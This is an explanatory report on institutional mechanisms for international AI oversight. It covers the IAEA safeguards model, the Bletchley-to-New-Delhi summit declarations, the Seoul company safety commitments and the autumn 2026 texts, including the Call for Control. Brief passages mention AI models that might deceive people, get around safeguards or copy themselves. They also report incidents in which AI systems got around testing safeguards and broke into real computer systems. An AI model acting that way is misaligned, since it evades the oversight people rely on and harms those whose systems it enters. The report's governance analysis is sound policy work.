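# Institutional mechanisms for international oversight of advanced AI development

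## What would count as international oversight of AI development?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. One such model can write software, answer a medical question and carry out a long task on a computer, whereas older AI programs each did a single job. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, so few organisations can afford it. Most of those that can are American companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or Chinese ones, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A few are based elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, but most governments have no frontier developer under their jurisdiction.

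Those governments still face the consequences. A company can offer its model over the internet to customers almost anywhere. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. After that, anyone can copy the model, and nobody can withdraw the copies. A criminal in one country can use a model from a second country to break into computers in a third.

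A government can regulate what foreign companies sell to its residents, but this reaches only deployment, which is the release or sale of a model to people outside the company. Development means training the model, testing it and using it inside the company, for example to write the company's own code. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. A rule that applies only once a product reaches the market does not cover development, so it matters whether an international text covers development or deployment.

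An oversight mechanism is a standing arrangement in which someone other than the developer sets rules for AI development or deployment, monitors either, or acts on what they find. It is international if several states set it up or agree to submit to it. A two-day summit where ministers discuss AI is not a mechanism in this sense, though ministers may create one there.

### Declarations and treaties

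A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines it as an agreement between states "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation". An agreement can therefore be a treaty even if states call it a convention, a charter or a statute. After signing a treaty, a state often has to ratify it to establish its consent to be bound.

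A declaration, by contrast, is a joint political text that states sign without taking on legal duties. Lawyers are still working out how to define such texts. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has a provisional definition, which the chair of its drafting committee presented in June 2026. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) explains that the key element is that the agreement "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The committee included "as such" to allow for indirect effects. For instance, lawyers may use a non-binding text to interpret a treaty, and a country's domestic law may give it legal force. The draft does not cover private companies, so it does not settle the status of a text that AI companies sign alongside governments.

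Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, collected governments' views for the Commission and found broad agreement that states are using these agreements more. Some governments told him that the core value of such agreements was their flexibility and informality, and that the Commission should take care to preserve those qualities.

An arrangement's legal form is not a reliable measure of how much oversight it provides. States can create a body without a treaty, as they did with the G7 and the G20, both of which *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, counts as informal intergovernmental organisations. They can also sign a binding treaty and set up almost nothing to monitor compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 outlaws a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate, only a small support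 unit that helps states carry out the treaty.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring is the regular collection of information on whether parties keep their commitments. The parties often supply this information themselves. For example, a developer might report every three months that it tested each new model before its staff began to use it. Collecting these reports is monitoring, but it does not establish whether they are true.

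Verification means someone else checks whether a report is true. In the same example, it begins when an outsider reads the test records or reruns the tests. Enforcement means others penalise a party or withhold a benefit from it when it breaks a commitment, for example through trade sanctions or the loss of a vote. Whether agreements need enforcement to change behaviour is an empirical question, separate from whether a given agreement provides for it.

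### The six questions

With these terms in hand, one can put the same six questions to any international text on AI, binding or not:

1. Do the signatories name or create a body?
2. What is that body's task?
3. Is there a plan with dates?
4. Who must report what, and to whom?
5. Can anyone else check the reports?
6. What follows a breach?

A text can be useful without good answers to all six questions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, does not inspect or punish anyone, because governments wanted it to provide a shared account of the science. But the answers help a reader tell whether a text sets up oversight or only expresses a hope for it, however impressive its title or long its list of signatures.

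### A full example: the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the model for several proposed AI agencies. Governments adopted its Statute in October 1956, more than a decade before the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature. The NPT relies on the IAEA rather than creating a second inspectorate. According to the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*, each member state without nuclear weapons undertakes to accept "safeguards", the IAEA's system of checks, under an agreement that it negotiates separately.

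*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for those agreements and gives the Agency a narrow task. Inspectors are to detect in good time whether a state has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons or unknown purposes, and the risk of early detection is meant to deter states from trying. Safeguards do not cover mines, ore-processing plants, or small quantities of material that the Agency exempts at a state's request. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as naval reactors, if it tells the Agency and makes the necessary arrangements.

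The state must keep accounts for all the nuclear material on its territory, whoever runs the plants, and report on a fixed schedule. Its first report, a list of everything subject to safeguards, is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It then reports changes in its stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happen, and the result of each physical stocktaking within 30 days of the count. If it believes that more than an agreed amount of material may be missing, it must report this without delay.

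The accounting is similar to a warehouse's. Each plant, or part of a plant, has its own books. If a plant begins the period with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 30, its books should show 90. If the stocktaking finds 89.5, the report lists the half-kilogram difference as "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal because no scale is perfect, so the Agency states the limits of accuracy along with the amount. The state is expected to explain any gap too large to be measurement error.

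This oversight depends on the Agency being able to check what the state reports. Its inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own records, measure the material themselves and take samples for analysis. They also seal containers and install cameras to monitor places between visits. In 2025 the Agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

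On routine inspections, however, inspectors have access only to the records and to "strategic points" that the Agency and the state have agreed on in advance. If the Agency finds the state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which may cover other places, but the state has to agree to the extra access. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Agency's Board of Governors, which can call on the state to act at once if the matter is urgent. The Agency must also protect any industrial secrets its inspectors come across, and AI companies would surely insist on the same protection.

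Checking that a declaration is accurate is easier than checking that it is complete, because a state could account for every gram at its declared plants and run another plant in secret. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the Agency has the right and the obligation to verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. But to reach a conclusion about all of a state's nuclear material, the Agency relies on an Additional Protocol, a further agreement that requires the state's consent. In June 2026 the European External Action Service (EEAS) reported that the Agency had drawn this "broader conclusion" for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 with the protocol in force.

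Under the Statute, inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 members, with seats reserved for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. It decides most matters by simple majority, and no member has a veto. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The Board does not have to prove that material was diverted. Under the 1972 template, it may also report a state when the Agency cannot verify that no diversion took place, so a state gains little by refusing access and arguing that diversion has not been proven.

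The Board itself can cut off the Agency's technical assistance and ask for the return of equipment, and the General Conference, where all members sit, can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote. These penalties are minor to a state that wants a bomb. Heavier penalties, such as binding economic sanctions, are up to the Security Council.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* observes that the IAEA's procedure for reporting non-compliance is nearly automatic on paper, because the rules use "shall" at each step. In practice, officials first seek clarification from the state, and governments on the Board weigh the politics. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) (2022) counted only six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

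### What the IAEA cannot do alone

The system depends on states' consent at almost every point. A state without nuclear weapons takes on the duty by joining the NPT, and its safeguards agreement lasts only as long as it remains a party. The treaty places no such duty on the five states it recognises as nuclear powers. A state may also object to any individual inspector, and the Agency must then propose someone else, although the Board can take up the matter if repeated refusals impede inspections.

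The other limit is dependence on the Security Council, to which the Board has reported Iran twice. The first time was in 2006, for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when it did not, as Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, and on 9 September 2026 it voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report the country to the Council again. When the Council met on the matter in October, Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China, which had voted against it, both hold a veto in the Council.

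The second case, Iran, is harder to interpret because of war. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation. The IAEA (2025) reported to its Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November, but the Agency halted all field verification in Iran in February 2026, when a new round of strikes began. Iran's ambassador has called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States reject this in their joint statement to the Board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), citing the Agency's own view that no technical or safety reason keeps inspectors out. Whichever side is right, inspectors cannot enter a country that refuses them.

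It can still make the refusal visible. The Agency has told governments that it can no longer monitor 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, and that it does not know the exact location of a newly declared plant at Isfahan. Its guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but by November 2026 it had not verified the stockpile for 17 months. The Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) that Iran ruled out talks that month on resuming inspections for as long as the United States threatened to attack.

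## What did the summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi set up?

Governments held four summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi, and issued at least one declaration each time. None of these declarations created a body like the IAEA, or any other body with authority over AI developers. Governments came closest in Seoul, where they agreed to work towards a network of research institutes and set themselves a deadline for proposals on dangerous AI capabilities. Sixteen companies also made written safety promises there. At the two later summits, governments mostly turned to other subjects.

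### Who signed

Britain called the first summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In its press release, the UK government (2023) called the agreement a world first. New Zealand joined a year later.

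At the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), with an annex on safety research, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China did not sign any of these texts.

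In February 2025 China signed again, this time the Paris Statement (a different text from the Paris Declaration of November 2026), but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had all signed at Bletchley, are also missing. The British and American refusals had little in common. A British spokesperson complained that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance", according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against "excessive regulation", as DW (2025) reported. More governance mechanisms in the text might have persuaded the United Kingdom to sign, but they would hardly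 have persuaded the United States.

Both countries signed in New Delhi a year later. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 signatories when the text was released, so a few seem to have joined afterwards. Of the original Bletchley signatories, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list.

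The table sets out the answers to the six questions, taking Seoul's three government texts together.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 28 states and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Leaders: 10 states and the EU. Ministers: 27 states and the EU | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 states, the EU and IFAD |
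| **Notable absences** | No leading AI country | China | United States, United Kingdom | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye |
| **Body** | None; support for a research network | None; "shared ambition" to develop a network of institutes | None for oversight; a platform for public interest AI, and support for two planned UN bodies | None for oversight; several voluntary platforms |
| **Task** | Research on frontier AI safety | Research, shared testing methods, possibly monitoring of incidents | Technical help and open AI resources | Sharing of tools, examples and training material |
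| **Plan with dates** | Meet again in 2024 | Proposals on severe risks before the Paris summit | Follow-up at other AI events | None |
| **Duty to report** | None | None; governments "intend" to report progress | None | None |
| **Outside check** | None | None; ministers see a role in "promoting credible external evaluations" | None | None |
| **Consequence of a breach** | None | None | None | None |

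### Networks and platforms

The signatories at Bletchley warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write policies to deal with them, each country in its own way. To help with the science, they resolved to "support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", but they did not settle who would belong to the network, run it or pay for it. They meant the network to include existing collaborations, so a government could meet this commitment without doing anything new.

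The leaders in Seoul were a little more concrete, backing one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models and study their risks) and other institutions "including supervisory bodies". This mention of supervisory bodies is the closest that any of the four summits came to naming an overseer. But the leaders were only supporting work already under way in their own countries, and they gave these bodies no powers or tasks.

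In the Statement of Intent, the same leaders declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They wrote that their steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, creating tests together, and monitoring harms and safety incidents, so each step was optional. They also said they intended to "report progress", but not to whom or how often. The network did form, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

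One passage of the Seoul ministerial statement leaves out models that a company trains and uses only internally. In it, the ministers accepted a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available". They may not have meant to exclude internal models, since the statement doesn't apply this limit where it discusses the risks of developing frontier models. Still, a government that wanted to oversee only products on the market could cite the passage in support.

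At the Paris summit, founding members launched a platform and "incubator" for public interest AI, to provide open resources and technical help in areas such as data, computing power and auditing. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and saw a need for a network of observatories on AI and jobs. These could all be useful, but none is tasked with monitoring frontier developers.

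The Paris signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. These are closer to oversight, since a panel can at least give governments a common account of the risks. Paris added political support for both, but the UN General Assembly had already provided for them in the Global Digital Compact, as the signatories acknowledged in the Paris Statement.

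The New Delhi declaration has the most named initiatives and the weakest language. The signatories "take note of" a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful AI projects for others to copy, and a network of scientific institutions. They "recognize the development of" the Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools, benchmarks and good practices. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text from India's Ministry of External Affairs. The Trusted AI Commons might well help a government that wants to test a model and lacks the tools, but no one has to use it or report what the tests found.

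### A plan with a deadline

Ministers in Seoul planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without measures to reduce it, and wanted to define the capabilities that could pose such a risk. Together these would amount to capability thresholds, which are agreed levels of what a model can do at which further duties begin.

They gave as examples models that might meaningfully help people outside any government develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that might be able or inclined to escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying themselves without permission, among other means. Inspectors need agreed thresholds to judge models against. If governments have not settled how much help with a weapon is too much, two honest testers can look at the same results and disagree about whether the developer should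 stop.

The ministers also had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as a first step in a wider push for global standards. The ministers looked forward to the final version of an independent scientific report on AI risks before the same summit, but that project was already under way.

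The next declaration, the Paris Statement, did not advance the plan for thresholds. It does not mention thresholds, severe risks or frontier models. Officials may have worked on proposals in the nine months between the two summits, but the statement includes none. Seoul's wording allowed this, because an "ambition" to have proposals "for consideration" does not oblige anyone to write or adopt them.

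The other texts set dates only for meetings, if at all. The Bletchley Declaration ends with "We look forward to meeting again in 2024." The Paris signatories listed several events, including a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference, at which they would "follow up on our commitments". The New Delhi signatories looked forward to "translating these aspirations into concrete actions" but named no time or place.

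### What the companies promised

The most detailed promises of the summit series came from companies. At the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France and Zhipu.ai from China, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. According to the full text in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France in February 2025.

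The framework was supposed to work roughly as follows. The company decides in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable, such as the point at which a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. It then assesses how close each model is to this threshold before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold, including security for unreleased model weights. If the safeguards are not enough, it follows a procedure set out beforehand. In the extreme case, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

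This goes further than what governments promised one another, because it covers development as well as deployment, has a deadline, and states what a developer must do when things go wrong. Its weakness is that the company does nearly all of the work itself, including choosing its own threshold, running or arranging the tests, and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Governments and other "trusted actors" were to have some input into the thresholds, but for governments this was again "as appropriate". A company could also change its approach, as long as it published an update with its reasons.

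The companies' commitments did not assign anyone in particular to check on them. The companies agreed to consider, where appropriate, results from outside evaluations, including third-party evaluations (tests by people who do not work for the developer). They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its own framework, which a company could do by saying that none take part.

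The companies promised to publish how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the more sensitive details with trusted actors such as their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they have their headquarters. This does little for most countries, because a government with no frontier developer headquartered on its territory has no claim to see more than the public does. The companies also left open what they should share before and during training. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses that problem.

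Some supporters acknowledged the commitments' limits. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up work on common standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. That seems a fair case for them, since a published framework at least lets outsiders hold a company to its own words, whatever it does later.

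### What came from the summits but not from the declarations

Bletchley produced more than its declaration shows. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the British government listed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by Bengio, among the summit's results. It also launched its own AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit. The declaration mentions neither the report nor the institute. The report became the International AI Safety Report, and the ministers in Seoul took note of its interim version and looked forward to the final one.

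At Bletchley, a smaller group that did not include China also made a separate statement about testing. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together on the subject. The same ten countries signed the Seoul Declaration with the EU six months later. The network that the leaders in Seoul wanted to build therefore came at least as much from this side agreement as from the declaration that China signed, and the Statement of Intent refers back to the side agreement.

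The scientific report and the institute exist because Britain decided to start them, and the Bletchley declaration did not commit it to either. The declaration may still have given the report some legitimacy, since its signatories agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks and a scientific report is an obvious way to do that.

### From safety to impact

The summits' focus changed, as their names show. Bletchley hosted the AI Safety Summit, Paris the AI Action Summit and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. At Seoul, between Bletchley and Paris, leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, and ministers gave each its own section of their statement. The Paris signatories put access to AI and the UN's development goals first, but they included a paragraph on "Trust and Safety", in which they noted the earlier voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing AI's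 risks to reliable information. The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the New Delhi text.

The companies' promises moved in the same direction. In New Delhi, developers announced the Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which were also voluntary. Under one of the two pledges, companies will jointly collect evidence to help governments make policy on employment, skills and productivity, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* reported. Governments could learn a lot from this evidence, but it concerns how people use AI, whereas the Seoul frameworks were about whether a company should build or release a model at all.

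Although interest in safety declined over the course of the summits, the number of named initiatives rose, from a loosely described research network at Bletchley to a long list of platforms, principles and playbooks in New Delhi. Mechanisms that bear on frontier developers grew from Bletchley to Seoul, which had the planned network, the deadline for thresholds and the companies' frameworks, and then shrank. The Paris and New Delhi declarations add nothing comparable, apart from the Paris declaration's support for the UN's panel and dialogue.

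The new themes are only one possible explanation for this change. The group also grew, and 92 signatories will usually agree to less than 11 will. American policy changed too, after a new administration took office between the Seoul and Paris summits. Four summits are too few to separate these explanations. Not every government would regard the change as a loss. For a country without a frontier developer, affordable computing power and trained staff may be more pressing than the internal safety procedures of a company in California.

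The United States, China and the United Kingdom again signed the same declaration in New Delhi, which they had not done in Paris. It is hard to infer much about oversight from this, though, because the declaration requires so little that signing it does not show whether they would accept a more demanding one.

### The next summit as the follow-up

One defence of the summits, easy to miss when reading the declarations individually, is that the series itself may be the oversight mechanism. Governments know they will meet again, with companies and journalists present, so a minister who made a promise at one summit may have to explain at the next what became of it. At Bletchley the signatories named future summits as one of the places where they would act on frontier risks, and the leaders in Seoul acknowledged "the value of AI Summit dialogues as a high-level forum". The series needs no treaty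 or permanent staff, and governments can adjust the agenda as the technology changes.

Some evidence suggests that an approaching summit prompts people to act. Before Bletchley, the British government encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies. In Seoul, companies made commitments with the next summit as their deadline. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* page (2024) shows that the government added more organisations to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the summit working as a deadline.

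The weakness of the summit series is that each host sets a new agenda. A deadline works best when someone at the meeting asks for the finished work, but none of the summit texts obliges the next host to ask. The Paris signatories commended the first two summits and noted the voluntary commitments, but they did not record which companies had published a framework. The New Delhi signatories did not mention the commitments. The series has no permanent secretariat to keep a list of promises and show it to each new host.

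The gaps between summits are also growing. Six months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, nearly nine between Seoul and Paris, and a year between Paris and New Delhi, and the next gap will be 16 months. A developer can train and release several models in that time, so even a host determined to follow up would be reviewing promises about systems that companies had already replaced.

*From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, notes that the New Delhi declaration has principles but no accountability mechanisms, and similarly calls for processes that outlast a single summit cycle. It looks to the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel to supply some of what is missing, which would move the follow-up out of the summit series.

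Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is in charge of preparations. Before the summit, governments, companies, researchers and civil society can discuss its topics at a series of events called Road to Geneva.

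Switzerland's plans for the Geneva summit have already shifted. The Swiss government, the Federal Council, stressed international law and fundamental rights when it first explained why it wanted to host. By August 2026 it had put prosperity alongside trust. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), it says it expects the summit to deliver "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" with a lasting effect. This could mean a monitoring scheme or another set of voluntary platforms.

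Swiss officials seem aware of the problem with follow-up. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, an account of a discussion with them, reports that they want to help give the series' outcomes some continuity. The responsible minister, Albert Rösti, said in July 2026 that AI governance must be "operational", according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). There is also demand for this outside government. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), which draws on a consultation, concluded that Switzerland should present the summit as an effort to build a practical "implementation layer" for international cooperation on AI.

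The government's August announcements did not include a review of what states and companies had promised at earlier summits, or a body to conduct one. If the Geneva summit does start either, it will need the next host's support fairly soon. The United Arab Emirates takes over in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026) and will be free to choose its own theme.

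## What do the agreements of autumn 2026 add?

Between September and early December 2026, governments and AI companies issued several texts on advanced AI, and Britain proposed one more. None of them creates an international body with authority over developers, but parts of them are new. Twenty governments asked the UN's member states to consider an international institution that would set standards and enable verification. No summit declaration had made that request before. The United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. In Paris, nine governments and nine companies promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

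### What each verb promises

The texts use quite different verbs. A useful way to compare them is by what a signatory would have to do, or fail to do, to break the promise.

- "Recognise", "acknowledge" and "affirm" report what the signatories believe. A government can hardly break such a sentence, short of announcing that it has changed its mind.
- "Explore" asks for a little work. One meeting of officials would satisfy it, even if they decided that nothing should happen.
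- "Aim to" and "seek to" name a goal. A signatory that misses the goal can still truthfully say that it tried.
- "Commit to establish" promises a result. If the thing never appears, the signatories have broken their word, although without a deadline nobody can say when.
- "Shall", in a treaty, creates a legal duty. A state that owes the IAEA a report within 30 days is in breach on the thirty-first.

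The G20's principles, the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration never use the word "shall", which governments usually avoid in declarations so that nobody mistakes the text for a treaty. The Call for Control does say that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but that statement does not assign a task to anyone in particular.

### The G20's Carolina Principles

Ministers of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. The meeting produced the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which lists 24 aims. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). China sent a vice minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行*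 (2026).

The principles cover "emerging technologies" and do not mention AI by name. Each of their three lists opens with "We aim to". Most of the aims concern money and markets, such as attracting private investment, speeding up permits for pilot projects and buying new technology for public services. Ministers also want regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a company can test a product under relaxed rules. Under the principles, governments considering regulation should weigh the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", among other factors.

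The ministers aim to apply existing sector rules where appropriate, and to write new ones only for problems that existing law cannot adequately address. This works reasonably well for AI products. A medicines regulator can check a diagnostic tool, and a banking regulator can check a system that scores loans. But no sector's regulator oversees the training of a general-purpose model, or what a developer does with it before release. The ministers want sector rules to govern the "use" of new technologies, so the principles cover deployment and largely leave out development. A government that wanted to regulate development could still argue that new rules are justified because existing law cannot adequately address frontier AI.

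According to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026), a White House official said before the meeting that Washington would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported afterwards that the principles call on members to avoid creating such bodies, but the official text contains no such sentence. In the closest passage, the ministers ask each government to write its own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies "while allowing for engagement in international discussions".

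That last clause looks like a compromise, because governments that oppose international inspectors can cite the first half of the sentence and those that want to negotiate about them can cite the second. China had reason to want the second half, since Jiang argued at the same meeting for a global system of AI governance based on broad consensus, and for the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards.

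The ministers dealt with AI directly in an accompanying statement issued the same day (G20, 2026). They wrote that they "will pursue practical measures" to develop, buy and deploy AI in public services, which is firmer language than any they used about risk. They also affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Only their encouragement to members to "advance measurement science for AI" might help a future inspector, since testers need better ways to measure what models can do. Neither document names a body, a deadline, a reporting duty, an outside check or a consequence for ignoring it.

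### The Call for Control

Nineteen days later, a different group of governments asked for much more. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control on 21 September, after incidents in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) makes requests of companies, of governments and regional organisations, and of UN member states.

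The leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. No summit declaration used a word as strong as "mandatory". But it is unclear who would mandate the testing, because the leaders addressed the request to the companies and not to their own parliaments. The term "pre-deployment" also leaves internal use uncovered. A company could fully meet the request by having outsiders test a model only in the week before its release.

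Government leaders and Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission, are asking governments and regional organisations to develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in all regions access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Although they lead such bodies themselves, they did not commit to sharing their own reports with one another.

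The most far-reaching request is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Each of these functions could mean little or a great deal, so they are best considered separately.

Standards would specify what developers should test for and how, but they would bind a developer only where a state wrote them into law. "Enable verification" is weaker than "verify". An institution that enables verification might use its own inspectors, as the IAEA does. Or it might only train national inspectors, approve private testing firms or supply the tools, and in the weakest version its staff would never enter a developer's premises.

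The institution would have the power to call governments together when a model crossed an agreed threshold. The leaders did not describe what the meeting could decide. The institution might have little power to enforce anything, but the IAEA's Board also has to leave heavy penalties to others.

The alarm needs two things that do not yet exist: agreement among governments on the thresholds that ministers first discussed in Seoul, and a way to know that a model has crossed one. If the model were still inside the company, knowing this would depend on the company reporting it or on an outsider having access during development. The Call explicitly asks only for tests before deployment.

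The phrase "explore creating" commits the leaders to very little. They did not name a government to lead the work, a UN forum to host it or a date for results. A state that does not want a new institution can point to the instruction to build on existing mechanisms. Still, heads of government have now put the idea of an international verifier of AI into a joint text, which diplomats can cite when they raise the idea at the UN.

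Counts of the signatories differ. The list on the Finnish president's website on 21 September has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The Dutch government published the Call a day later, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice, once for each signatory. The list stayed open to other leaders.

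Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call. The request for an institution therefore came mainly from governments with few frontier developers to open to it. Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye signed, although they belong to the G20 and, if Lutnick's count is right, had agreed to the Carolina Principles less than three weeks earlier. They evidently did not think that preserving national sovereignty ruled out an international institution.

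### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China held separate bilateral talks. Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments described the outcome in separate statements, so outsiders have to piece together what they agreed on from both.

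The Chinese and American accounts of the dialogue only partly match. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) says the purpose is to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House reported that the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The White House used the term in its name for the forum. This may only be a change of label, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" quite broadly to mean AI. But if American officials took the term literally, they might consider an accident with an ordinary model outside the forum's scope.

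The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has given the most detailed explanation of the channel, which should let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public statements leave out what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel and what either side should do after an alert.

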